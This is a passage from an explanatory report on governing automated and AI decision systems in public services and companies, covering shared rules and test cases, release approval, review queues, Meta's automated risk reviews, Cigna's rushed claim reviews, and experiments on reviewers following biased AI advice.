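The definition belongs in one place, with a version number and a start date. Ideally, all five systems fetch the current limit from there, so that a change in January reaches them all that month. A purchased product may need its own copy. The inventory should list every such copy, so the owner knows which teams to contact and can set a deadline. A language model's instructions should include the full definition, since "current income" alone leaves the meaning open. If each decision record also includes the rule version, staff can later find everyone a system assessed under the wrong version.

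Some governments publish rules in a form that computers can run. *Decision Model and Notation*, a technical standard for this, uses tables that list conditions and outcomes. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes such work in New Zealand, Denmark, France and Australia, most of it still at the pilot stage and limited to precise rules such as those for benefits and taxes. An organisation that isn't ready for this can start by writing its rules in a shared document.

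The next step is a common set of test cases. Each consists of the facts about an invented person and the correct answer, which the rule's owner decides before any system sees the case. Useful cases include:

- incomes just below, exactly at and just above each limit;
- people for whom a disputed term changes the result;
- households whose members should get different answers;
- past complaints that turned out to be justified.

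Staff should run these cases in a copy of each system, so that no real letters go out. If a system uses a language model to make decisions, one run per case isn't enough. When the model gets a case wrong in 5% of runs, ten runs have only a 40% chance of revealing the error, and it takes 59 runs to raise that chance to 95%. Staff should also reword the facts between some of the runs.

In *Rules-as-Code vs SLMs for US Benefits Eligibility*, the developer jcatster7 published 199 test cases for six US benefit programmes. Two separate computer programs gave identical answers to all of them, though this doesn't prove that either applies the law correctly, because both could contain the same misunderstanding. Switching from the 2025 rules to the 2026 rules changed 33 answers. Three of those changes affected whether a person qualified, and the other 30 affected only the amount. A department that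 updated its rules late would get all 33 wrong.

The number of test cases also matters. *AllotNet* (2026) describes a model for allocating humanitarian aid that runs in four programming languages. A shared set of 2,000 test cases exposed a discrepancy, caused by rounding differences, that a set of eight had not. If a fault affects one case in 500, eight random cases have less than a 2% chance of including it, while 2,000 have a 98% chance. Cases chosen at the limits find many faults with far fewer attempts, but only faults that somebody anticipated.

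### Reading the results

Suppose the city runs six cases through its five systems before correcting anything. It runs the heating system's language model ten times on each case. In every case, pay before tax is a quarter higher than take-home pay. An asterisk marks a wrong answer.

| Monthly take-home pay | Correct answer | Housing benefit | School meals | Transport pass | Childcare | Heating grant |
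|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €1,000 | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| €1,580 | Accept | Accept | Refuse* | Refuse* | Accept | Accept |
| Exactly €1,600 | Refuse | Accept* | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse in 7 of 10 runs* |
| €1,500, plus €250 child benefit | Accept | Accept | Refuse* | Accept | Refuse* | Accept |
| €1,500, €1,500, then €1,620 | Accept | Accept | Refuse* | Accept | Accept | Refuse* |
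| €1,000, with a flatmate who takes home €1,400 | Accept | Refuse* | Refuse* | Refuse* | Refuse* | Refuse* |

The housing system looked right when the cleaner applied, but it accepts people at the limit as well as below it. The school meals system refuses nearly everyone near the limit because it uses pay before tax. It gets the €1,600 case right only by luck, so a test containing only cases that should be refused would have made it look accurate.

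The flatmate case matters most. All five systems take household members from the city's address register, which doesn't record who shares living costs. If staff had only compared the systems with each other, they would have seen five matching answers and missed the problem.

Each disagreement goes into a log with the case, the answers, the rule version, the cause, the person responsible for correcting it, and a deadline. Here the transport team has to bring forward its update, and the housing team has to change one comparison in its code. The heating team could have the language model copy figures from the payslips while ordinary software calculates the average and applies the limit. The model would then have no influence over the rule, but it could still misread the payslips. When Roy and colleagues removed required qualifications from CVs and asked the models to check for them, one model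 detected the omission only 26% of the time, and the best did so 87% of the time.

Some disagreements between systems should stay. Suppose the childcare department points out that national law funds its scheme and requires it to count child benefit. The rule's owner then records an exception with the legal reference, the name of whoever approved it and a date to review it. "Refuse" becomes the correct answer for childcare in the fourth case, and the next test will flag the system if it starts to accept. Without this record, a new employee who notices the difference in two years might mistake it for an error and remove it.

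After the corrections, staff run every case again in every system, because a change to one rule can break another.

### When the same rule does harm

A uniform rule can treat people unequally if their circumstances differ. Suppose a council helps only households that take home €1,600 or less. A household in the city centre that takes home €1,650 and pays €1,000 in rent is refused, though it has only €650 left. One on the outskirts that takes home €1,550 and pays €500 in rent gets help, though it has €1,050 left. The council could fix this by setting the limit on income after rent, which would keep one rule for everyone and account for differences in rent.

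Averaging income over three months suits people with steady jobs but not a hotel worker who earns most of her income in summer. The city would refuse her in September, just as her pay stops. Averaging over a year can be unfair in other ways, as Robodebt showed, so the owner might set a different rule for seasonal work.

In hiring, a single score threshold may not suit every job. Roy and colleagues advise employers to calibrate a screening model for each job, for instance with a small pilot. A hospital that recruits surgeons and software engineers can apply the same standard to both, "meets every required qualification", but may still need a different score threshold for each job.

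A difference is justified if the team can name a fact about the person, the place or the law that explains it, and would treat anyone else with that fact in the same way. Long-standing software behavior doesn't meet that test. The Medicaid case involved both justified and unjustified differences. A 2010 law let states choose whether to cover more low-income adults, so two people with the same income could legitimately get different answers in different states. No such fact justified the differences in the household checks.

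Variation can also help an organisation learn. In an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), Kahneman said that noise is very useful only when there is a selection process, as in evolution. If two districts use different thresholds, the city can recheck samples of their refusals after a year and adopt the threshold that produced fewer wrong ones. If nobody makes the comparison, residents are treated inconsistently and the city learns nothing. This kind of trial suits thresholds that the city is free to choose, not conditions set by law.

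No rule covers every case, and a mistake in the shared definition affects all five departments at once. Caseworkers therefore still need to be able to override a result and record why. If caseworkers in one district keep recording the same reason for overrides, the owner should consider changing the rule.

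## Approving new uses when there is pressure to skip steps

Shared rules and test cases protect people only if a system has to pass the tests before it starts deciding cases. Release approval is meant to ensure that, but it is also the step a team most wants to skip when its launch is a week away.

### From request to sign-off

Suppose the invented city wants to extend its housing benefit system to a disability supplement. The software would stay the same, but many of the new claimants move on and off sick pay, so their stated income often differs from payroll records for innocent reasons. The old test results don't reliably show how well the system would work for them, so the extension needs its own approval.

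| Step | Who does it | What they produce |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Head of benefits, as the system's owner | Updated inventory entry, number of people affected, estimated wrong suspensions now and after the change |
| Tier | Central unit, within three working days | Confirmed risk tier and a list of the tests required |
| Tests | Benefits team and supplier | Results on shared test cases and past claims, bias tests, a fallback that staff have tried out |
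| Review | Specialists who did not build or buy the system | Written findings, each tied to a criterion |
| Decision | One senior official outside the benefits service | Approval, approval with conditions, or refusal |
| Access | IT department | A live connection to the payments system, for the approved version only |

The sign-off should state exactly what it covers, such as version 4.2, a threshold of 0.8, supplement claimants only, and up to 3,000 suspensions a year. If it reads only "benefits AI approved", the team can later argue that it covers almost anything.

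The city also has to decide who may refuse a request. The data protection officer, the security team and the lawyers could each block a request on their own subject only, and everyone else would advise. Whoever refuses names the criterion the request failed and the evidence that would meet it. If the head of benefits disagrees, she can appeal to the city's chief executive, who may overrule any objection except a legal one, in writing and under his own name. A reviewer's silence should never count as approval, so a request left unanswered for ten working days goes to the reviewer's manager.

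#### Which changes need a new approval

A system needs a new approval when:

- it starts to decide about different people, or makes a different decision about the same people;
- someone changes its threshold, decision rule or input data;
- the supplier replaces the model;
- it takes over a step that a person used to do;
- its output starts to feed another system.

Rewording a help page needs no approval. For changes that are harder to classify, the team can rerun the shared test cases and send the change to review if any answer differs. It should compare the results with those of the last approved version, not last month's. Otherwise, a team could lower the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 in five "minor" steps of 0.02 without anyone reviewing the total change.

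*Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) reports interviews with six officials from six German agencies about how they obtain approval for digital projects. The officials went to the approving units when they started a project, processed a new kind of data, moved to a new stage such as an internal prototype, or added a feature. After approval, the agencies generally did not treat oversight as a continuing task. The triggers for seeking approval all depend on the project team doing something and reporting it. If a supplier updates its model, the team has no reason to ask for approval, so the contract has to require the supplier to give notice of updates.

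#### Exceptions that end by themselves

Sometimes waiting does more harm than launching. Suppose the city's heating grant has to open on 1 November, before the cold weather, and the bias tests need another three weeks. The official who decides on approvals could grant an exception for the missing tests alone. The record would contain:

- the requirement that the city is waiving, and the reason;
- who asked for the exception and who granted it;
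- the protection that replaces the tests, in this case that caseworkers decide every refusal;
- the end date, 28 November, and what happens then.

On 28 November the system's connection to the payments system closes automatically unless the tests are complete and the official has approved the results. If staff had to remember to close it, they would probably leave it open when busy. The city could allow one renewal, granted by someone more senior. If a team needs a second renewal, either the requirement is unrealistic or the team never intended to meet it.

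### Why teams skip steps

Some teams skip approval because their employer rewards them for launching. Allyn and Bond (2025) reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* that Meta evaluates its product teams partly on how quickly they launch. The company was also trying to move faster because of competition from TikTok, OpenAI and others. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told them that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have little incentive to put privacy first.

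A fixed launch date adds to the pressure because a refusal then means breaking a promise. OpenAI knew in April 2024 that it would have little time to test its GPT-4o model. A company representative quoted by the Sun Journal said the testers and senior managers had agreed on a "fallback plan" in advance. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. This is the company's own account, but the idea is good because a reviewer can refuse more easily when the organisation has something else ready to launch.

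#### Nobody knows who decides

Teams may also go ahead because they cannot find out whose approval they need. *Stress-testing university AI governance* (Poudyal, 2026) tested whether the written rules of five universities in Western Australia could settle unfamiliar uses of AI. Poudyal applied 15 invented scenarios to each university's public documents, 133 in total, which gave 75 cases. A case counted as governed if the documents contained either a complete rule or a named decision-maker with criteria, a procedure and a way to seek review.

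Only 20 of the 75 cases passed. These were 16 of the 25 in which AI assisted a person and 4 of the 25 in which a person delegated a task to AI. None of the cases in which AI acted largely on its own passed. For example, all five universities had a way to approve AI that remembers a student's work within one course, but none had a way to approve AI that builds a profile of the student across courses.

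In 50 cases, Poudyal found that the universities' documents named a role but not the criteria or procedure that the person in it would need to decide. No case lacked a role altogether, and no two current rules directly contradicted each other. Appointing another committee would therefore leave most of the problem unsolved.

These results probably make the universities look less prepared than they are. Poudyal did the scoring alone and used only public documents, so internal procedures did not count. One missing element could fail a case. The scenarios with the most independent AI described possible futures that the rules' writers may not have considered. Many of the scenarios concerned students' use of AI rather than decisions about students.

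The city could easily use this method. It could write ten invented requests, such as adding a language model to the childcare system, and ask two employees to work out separately from the city's policies who decides each request, by what criteria and by when. If their answers differ, a real team would face the same confusion.

When an organisation gives authority over AI to a single role, the person in that role often cannot halt a deployment, according to *Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026). The paper cites a survey by the audit firm Schellman in which 42% of organisations had given this authority to one role, typically the chief information officer.

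#### Reviewers as opponents

In the German agencies, data protection, security and accessibility each had separate units or officers, who could often veto a project. These reviewers rarely took part in development, so officials described the relationship as adversarial. Projects went back and forth while teams redefined their scope. Some officials reported "self-censorship", reducing a project's scope before showing it to the approving units.

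Cutting a project back can be good if the team drops something unlawful. But reviewers never see what the team removed, so they cannot point out that a small change would have made it acceptable. A team that has learned to tell reviewers less may also fail to mention something that is still in the project.

Officials who had worked in mixed steering groups, where reviewers helped manage the project, reported more successful projects and smoother approval. Schmitz and colleagues recruited all six interviewees through a course on AI in the public sector that the lead researcher coordinated, and the officials judged their own projects' success. The interviews help explain how approval goes wrong, but they cannot show how often it does or how much steering groups help.

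#### Shortcuts that seem harmless

A team that skips a step once and sees no harm will find it easier to skip again. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing seven people. Hot gas had damaged the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights. Each time the shuttle returned safely, engineers and managers became more willing to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan concluded that they had mostly followed their procedures but had gradually come to accept more damage as normal.

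A run of good results is weak evidence that a shortcut is safe. If skipping a test has a 5% chance of letting a serious fault through, a team that skips it ten times still has about a 60% chance of seeing no serious fault. NASA could at least inspect the shuttle's seals after each flight, but a lender rarely finds out which applicants it wrongly refused. Earnest kept lending even though its compliance officer had not received the required certificates.

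### GPT-4 in India

One reported case involved the Deployment Safety Board, a joint approval board of Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft says the companies established the board's processes in 2021. Once a model reached certain levels of capability, the board was supposed to review it before its first release or its use in another product.

In 2022 Microsoft quietly began testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India, according to the NZ Herald. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher in OpenAI's governance division, said in 2024 that he had been told Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval. He also said safety procedures at OpenAI rarely seemed to slow anything down. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Microsoft denied the claim about India when it first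 appeared.

In 2026 Rosie Campbell, another former OpenAI employee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India before the board evaluated it. According to CryptoRank, she said the model posed no major risk, but she wanted safety processes that "we know are being followed reliably". CryptoRank also reported that the incident was one of the warning signs behind the OpenAI board's brief dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Two former employees therefore support the claim, though Kokotajlo was repeating what others had told him.

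The approval problem with Bing can also arise with systems that decide who gets a loan. Microsoft told Semafor that it began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using earlier models. If staff later put a newer model into that test, they may not have thought of it as a release. An approval policy should therefore cover any test on members of the public and any new model added to an existing test. In the city, a pilot that stops 200 people's payments needs approval as much as a full launch does.

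### How a queue turns into pressure

Slow approval gives teams a reason to skip it, and approval can become slow quite suddenly. Suppose the city's reviewers can complete an average of 10 reviews a month. Requests arrive at random, and some reviews take much longer than others. In the standard model of such a queue:

average months from request to approval = 1 ÷ (reviews possible per month − requests per month)

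With 8 requests a month, the average wait is 1 ÷ (10 − 8), or half a month. With 9.5 requests, it is 1 ÷ (10 − 9.5), or two months. Teams wait four times as long even though demand has risen by less than a fifth.

| Requests a month | Average time to approval | Requests open on average | Chance of waiting over a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 days | 1 | under 1% |
| 8 | Half a month | 4 | 14% |
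| 9 | 1 month | 9 | 37% |
| 9.5 | 2 months | 19 | 61% |
| 9.9 | 10 months | 99 | 90% |
| 10 or more | Keeps growing | Keeps growing | Approaches 100% |

Review queues build up because reviewers cannot carry unused time over to a later week. If no request arrives in the first week of May, that week's capacity is lost, and the five requests that arrive in the second week have to queue. A team that is busy 80% of the time soon catches up, but one that is busy 95% of the time rarely does. Leaving reviewers idle for one day in five keeps the queue short, though a manager may see that idle time as a reason to cut the team.

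When approval requests arrive at 9.5 a month, a team that plans to launch in a month has a 61% chance of missing its date, even if its system is perfect. The team's manager can see that the delay has nothing to do with safety, which makes it easier to justify launching without approval.

Skipping approval also makes the approval figures look better. If one team in ten launches without asking for approval, requests fall from 9.5 to 8.55 a month and the average approval time drops from two months to about three weeks. A manager who watches only the approval time would conclude that the process is working well.

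The model is a simplification. If every review took the same amount of time, the average at 9.5 requests would be about one month instead of two. But teams often submit requests together before the end of a quarter, which makes the queue longer than the formula predicts.

The city could hire enough staff to complete one more review a month. At 9.5 requests a month, this would cut the average time in the queue from two months to 20 days. It could instead send the lowest-risk third of requests to a faster route. The main queue would then receive 6.33 requests a month, and the average time there would fall to 1 ÷ 3.67 months, or about eight days, if the fast route took none of the reviewers' time. If each fast-route request took a fifth as long to review as a normal one, the main queue would average about ten days.

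### Meta's automated risk reviews

Meta planned to go much further than sending a third of reviews to a faster route. In May 2025 Allyn and Bond, reporters at the US broadcaster NPR, described internal documents showing that the company intended to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. These assessments cover product changes, such as new features and algorithm updates, rather than decisions about individuals.

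Until then, a product team needed risk assessors' approval before it could send an update to billions of users. Under the new process, the team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision", which lists the risks and the requirements for dealing with them. The team itself then confirms that it has met the requirements. People no longer review projects by default, but they still review some, including those with new risks and those whose teams ask for a review. EMARKETER's *Meta to automate risk assessments and project launch decisions, reducing human oversight* cited a report by The Information that privacy teams might also lose their authority to delay launches.

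Meta disputed this, saying that it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing the decisions that no person had reviewed. Yet the documents showed that it was considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". He said that people wrote rules in advance, such as when a product must delete data, that software applied them, and that issues the rules did not cover went to a person.

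Both descriptions could be accurate, since people can write the rules while software decides which ones apply to a project. If the rule is "delete location data after 30 days", software may well apply it more reliably than a tired reviewer. The weak point is the questionnaire, because a team that doesn't realise its new feature reveals where teenagers live won't mention it, and the software will have nothing to flag. Krieger said that some earlier self-assessments at Meta had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, was more favourable and thought automation could reduce duplicated effort if people still checked it.

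In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation. The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025) quoted a memo in which Michel Protti, the chief privacy officer for products, said that moving away from manual reviews had produced more accurate results, so the company needed fewer roles in some areas. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* noted that the affected teams seemed to be those responsible for complying with Meta's 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, under which the company paid $5 billion over privacy violations. It also cautioned that the published parts of the memo mentioned automation, not AI, and that ordinary process improvements could explain the cuts.

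By March 2026 Meta was running a wider programme with AI "at its core", according to *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026). The company conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year. AI fills in documents, finds the relevant requirements and scans proposals for problems. In most cases it does a first pass and experts check its accuracy, with manual processes as "the fallback". Protti wrote that the company was identifying risks earlier and applying safeguards more consistently, but gave no figures for missed risks before or after the change, so nobody outside Meta can tell whether the new reviews are better or worse than the old ones.

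Suppose a company automates 18,000 of its 20,000 reviews a year, and the automated reviews miss a serious risk in 1% of cases. Each year, 180 projects would then go ahead with a serious risk that no person has considered. Auditors who recheck 300 of the automated reviews would find about three of these projects. That gives them a rough error rate and can show that the automated process needs changing, but the other 177 or so projects stay in use without human review.

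### What each remedy costs

A tiered route like the city's saves the most time but depends on putting requests in the right tier. At 9.5 requests a month, the third that go to a lower tier come to 38 a year. Suppose two of the 38 belong in the top tier. If reviewers pick 4 of the 38 at random for a full review, they have a 20% chance of catching at least one of the two. If they pick 19, the chance rises to 76%, but the average time in the main queue goes back up to almost half a month. The city could save effort by checking only the requests most likely to be in the wrong tier, such as those a team has moved down a tier since its first draft.

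Pre-approved designs are another way to save time. For example, the city could approve a design that uses only data from the claim form and lets software grant benefits automatically, but leaves every refusal to a caseworker. A department would then have to prove only that it follows the design exactly, and could get approval in a day. But a mistake in the design would affect every department that uses it, so the design needs an owner, an expiry date and a list of the systems built on it.

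Approval is harder to skip if the live system won't work without it. The city's payments system could accept instructions only from versions on an approved list, which the IT department controls. APRA often found no such barrier at financial firms. A barrier can also block an urgent repair on a Saturday night, so the city would need an emergency route that opens for, say, 48 hours, alerts the reviewers and creates an exception automatically. The city should also let anyone on duty *stop* a system without approval, since a delay only prolongs the harm.

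Exceptions with an end date take staff time, because someone has to finish the missing work or argue for a renewal. They can also hurt the people the system serves. If the heating grant's connection closes on 28 November, applications will pile up unless caseworkers are ready to take over.

Finally, reviewers should not report to the head of the product team, who could delay their promotion because they delayed a launch. But reviewers who only appear at the end become the opponents that German officials described. Reviewers can join the project early and still have a separate manager decide their pay and promotion. After six months of helping to design a system, though, they will find it hard to judge it impartially. For top-tier systems, a second reviewer who has not worked on the project should make the final assessment. This takes more staff, so it makes sense only for the systems that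 could do the most harm.

If an organisation can make only one change at first, a faster route for low-risk requests is probably the best choice, because it frees time for everything else. Systems that can stop someone's income or care also need the technical barrier from the start.

### Warning signs

An organisation can often see approval weakening before anyone is harmed. Here is an invented year in the city:

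| Quarter | Systems launched | Launched on an exception | Approved only after launch | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Second | 26 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Third | 27 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Fourth | 25 | 9 | 4 | 0 |

The share of launches that relied on an exception rose from 8% to 36%. Each exception may have had a good reason, but by the fourth quarter teams were treating exceptions as a normal way to launch. Someone should check which requirement the exceptions waive most often. If seven out of nine waive the bias test, the city may need more testers.

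An approval dated after launch means the reviewers approved a use that was already affecting people. Staff can backdate a form, so the auditor should compare the sign-off time in the approval software with the time of the first real decision in the system's log.

If a quarter passes without refusals, teams may have learned to prepare better requests, or reviewers may have stopped objecting. Internal audit can check by submitting a request with a planted fault, such as a fallback that depends on a department with no spare staff. If the reviewers approve it, they are probably not reading closely.

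Other signs include:

- the same exception coming up for a third renewal;
- a large project arriving as several small requests, each just below the limit for a higher tier;
- reviewers completing more reviews each month with no extra staff;
- fewer requests while spending on AI rises.

### Whether strict approval drives use out of sight

Some managers object that a demanding approval process makes staff hide what they do. The German interviews give this some support. Officials scaled back their projects before showing them to the approving units, although none reported launching anything in secret.

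Surveys show that unapproved AI use is common but provide little evidence about its cause. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi collected figures from several industry surveys. In one, 66% of employees at large organisations had used unauthorised AI tools. According to an IBM report that covered 602 organisations, the share of organisations with a data breach that had incidents involving unapproved AI rose from 20% to 43% in a year. The share of organisations that required IT approval before deploying AI tools fell from 45% to 38%.

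If strict approval were the main cause of hidden use, hidden use should have fallen when approval requirements did. These figures are at least a reason not to assume that looser rules will bring hidden use into the open. But they don't settle the question, because they come from different surveys and nobody compared strict organisations with lenient ones. IBM studied only organisations that had data breaches, and companies that sell security products have a reason to publish alarming numbers. "Unauthorised use" also includes uses that don't affect anyone's benefits, such as an employee asking a chatbot to fix the grammar in an email.

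An organisation can work out when the objection holds for its own systems. Suppose 100 planned uses each contain a serious fault. A thorough review takes two months and finds 70% of the faults it looks for, while a lighter review takes a week and finds 50%.

| Review | Uses hidden from reviewers | Uses reviewed | Faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough, few teams hide | 20 | 80 | 56 |
| Thorough, many teams hide | 40 | 60 | 42 |
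| Light | 10 | 90 | 45 |

The thorough review still finds more faults than the light one if 20 teams avoid it, but fewer if 40 do. The city can use the two overlapping searches described earlier, through sign-in logs and a staff survey, to estimate roughly how many uses are hidden.

The thorough review takes two months mostly because requests wait in a queue. At 6.33 requests a month, the same review takes about eight days. The city can therefore shorten the wait without lowering its standards, which removes much of the incentive to hide new uses.

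It also matters how easily a team could hide a system. Software that suspends payments needs access to the payments system, so the IT department can block that access until someone has approved the software. The department can't block a caseworker from using a chatbot on a private phone this way, so the city should offer an approved tool that does the same job and answer requests for new tools within days.

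## Keeping human review of individual decisions effective

Once an organisation has approved a system, its case reviewers are often the last people who can correct a wrong decision before it does harm. Managers rely on them to do so, and a system that errs in 5% of cases is much easier to defend if a person checks every decision, but those checks may catch most of the errors or almost none.

### What a reviewer needs

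To change a wrong outcome, a reviewer needs time to read the file, information that the system lacked, the authority to override it, and no penalty for doing so.

Time is the easiest of these to calculate. Suppose a national benefits agency decides 1,000 disability claims a day and reviewing each one properly takes 10 minutes. The reviews take 10,000 minutes a day, and a reviewer who works 7 hours has 420 minutes, so the agency needs about 24 reviewers on duty every day. If holidays, illness and training take up a fifth of working days, it has to employ 30.

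The agency then extends the system to other benefits. The volume quadruples to 4,000 cases a day, but the agency hires nobody. The same 24 reviewers now have 2.5 minutes per case instead of 10, and the agency would need 96 reviewers to restore the original time. No manager chose to weaken the review, and the agency can still truthfully tell the public that a person checks every case. A team seeking release approval to extend a system should therefore have to state how many minutes each reviewer will have per case afterwards.

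A reviewer who has only the information the system used will usually repeat its mistakes. Reviewers need the original documents and a way to contact the claimant, the claimant's doctor or anyone else who knows something missing from the file.

Reviewers' authority to reject a recommendation depends on how much effort it takes to disagree. Suppose the agency's reviewers can accept a recommendation with one click, but overriding it takes 15 minutes because they need to complete a form and get a supervisor's signature. A reviewer with a target of 42 cases a day falls one and a half cases behind with every override. The agency can remove most of this penalty by asking for a short written reason whether reviewers accept or override, excluding time spent on overrides from the target, and having supervisors check a sample of overrides afterwards. It still needs the written reasons because unrecorded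 overrides, like those alleged at Earnest, let reviewers' own biases affect decisions.

### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

The best-known dispute over rushed reviews concerns Cigna, a large US health insurer. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal documents about a Cigna process called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"). According to the documents, Cigna's doctors used it to refuse more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, 300,000 reviews take about 100 hours, compared with 50,000 hours at 10 minutes each.

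Cigna drew up a list of tests and treatments and the diagnoses it accepted as a reason for each. Software compared the codes on each bill with this list and sent claims that did not match to one of the company's doctors to refuse. Former employees said the doctors signed these refusals in batches without opening the patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said signing 50 took 10 seconds. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds.

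One of the refused claims was for a $350 blood test. Nick van Terheyden's doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and the test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay because the test was not "medically necessary". When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, saying his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid. The fact that persuaded the outside doctor was in the medical record, but the software had compared only the codes.

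Cost helps to explain why the reviews were so quick. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary refusal, which a nurse and then a doctor examined, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims. In 2014 the company considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list, which it estimated would lead to more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. A full review would have cost more than that, so the refusals would save money only if reviewers spent little time on them. Since a doctor's signature on an unread file doesn't protect patients, an organisation in this position could pay the small claims, or admit that the decisions are automated and give people an easy way to reach a reviewer who will read the file.

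Cigna also sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases each had handled. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in two months. The company expected only 5% of people to appeal, so appeals would have revealed few of the mistakes.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". In a later statement, it said that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that it automatically pays 94% of the claims checked this way, and that the refusals make up less than 1% of all its claims. It added that the check takes place after treatment, so nobody goes without care, and that most patients pay nothing extra. Cigna also said that its doctors do review claims whose codes don't match and have no incentive to refuse them, but it did not say how long they spend on each one. The 94% figure doesn't address the dispute, which is about how carefully doctors reviewed the other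 6%.

The company added that the software only matches codes and uses no algorithms or AI. That distinction may matter in court, but a reviewer can't find an error in 1.2 seconds, whether or not the software uses AI.

#### The lawsuit

Patients sued Cigna in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California in July 2023. The court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) found that three of the six plaintiffs had never had a claim go through PxDx. None of the three had received the letter Cigna sends when it refuses a claim through PxDx.

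The judge, Dale Drozd, also dismissed the plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits, but he let others proceed, including one that Cigna had breached its duty to members of its plans. The plaintiffs say the plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Courthouse News quoted Drozd as saying that a process in which the medical director merely "pushes the button" conflicts with the plan's plain language. A judge takes the plaintiffs' allegations as true at this stage, so the ruling does not establish what Cigna's doctors did. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that it broke federal benefits law and that PxDx is an "algorithm".

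The 1.2-second figure still rests on leaked documents and former employees' accounts, which no court has tested at trial. By 24 August 2026, two of the six plaintiffs remained and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Both sides proposed giving the plaintiffs until 29 October to ask for permission to represent other patients as a class. The trial is set for 30 November 2027, and a second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

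### Whether reviewers correct biased advice

People who have several minutes for each decision can also let a system's bias affect their choices. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) describes a University of Washington experiment with 528 people in the United States, recruited online. For each of up to four vacancies, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white, and two others were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. These four were about equally well qualified, while the fifth clearly lacked the qualifications. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate therefore had to choose two people from one group and one from the other.

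Participants made their first choice without help. After that they saw recommendations that they believed came from an AI system but that the researchers had set. The "moderate" level of bias copied the average preference that three real language models had shown when ranking similar CVs. These are the results for well-paid jobs:

| Recommendations | Share favouring white candidates | Chance that participants chose mostly white candidates |
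|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Only white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Only the other group | 0% | 9% |

People reproduced the system's preference almost exactly when its bias was moderate, and resisted a little when the bias was total. The recommendations influenced even participants who rated them as poor. When the system recommended only non-white candidates for well-paid jobs, these participants were about 45 percentage points less likely to choose mostly white candidates than without advice.

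The four main candidates were equally good, so participants had little reason to reject any single recommendation. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that bias can pass through a reviewer unnoticed, but weaker evidence about how often reviewers miss an error that is visible in the file. Most participants also had little or no hiring experience, and nobody's job depended on their choices.

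The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested professionals instead. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and play a game that measured whether they repaid money lent to them. The researchers used the results to train models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans, while the "fair" models ignored both.

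In summer 2023, 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking chose one of these applicants from each of 12 pairs. The researchers randomly gave them advice from a fair model, advice from a generic model or no advice, and paid them based on how well one of their chosen applicants performed.

These professionals followed the advice much less than the Americans did. Even when the model graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose the higher-graded one only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Most would have earned more by always following the model.

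The biased advice still changed who was chosen. Without AI, the professionals somewhat favoured women. The fair model removed this preference, while the generic model turned it into a preference for men and led to discrimination against Italians. The fair model did not reduce bias by nationality. The researchers had warned everyone who used the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, so an on-screen warning is not enough.

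The two experiments had different results on how closely people follow AI, perhaps because of their designs. In one, the candidates were equally good, so reviewers lost nothing by following the advice. In the European experiment, the applicants differed, and the professionals had money at stake and preferences of their own. But neither group of reviewers reliably corrected the AI's bias. The European reviewers also added some of their own. Those who said they preferred a certain gender or nationality chose such applicants more often, with or without AI.

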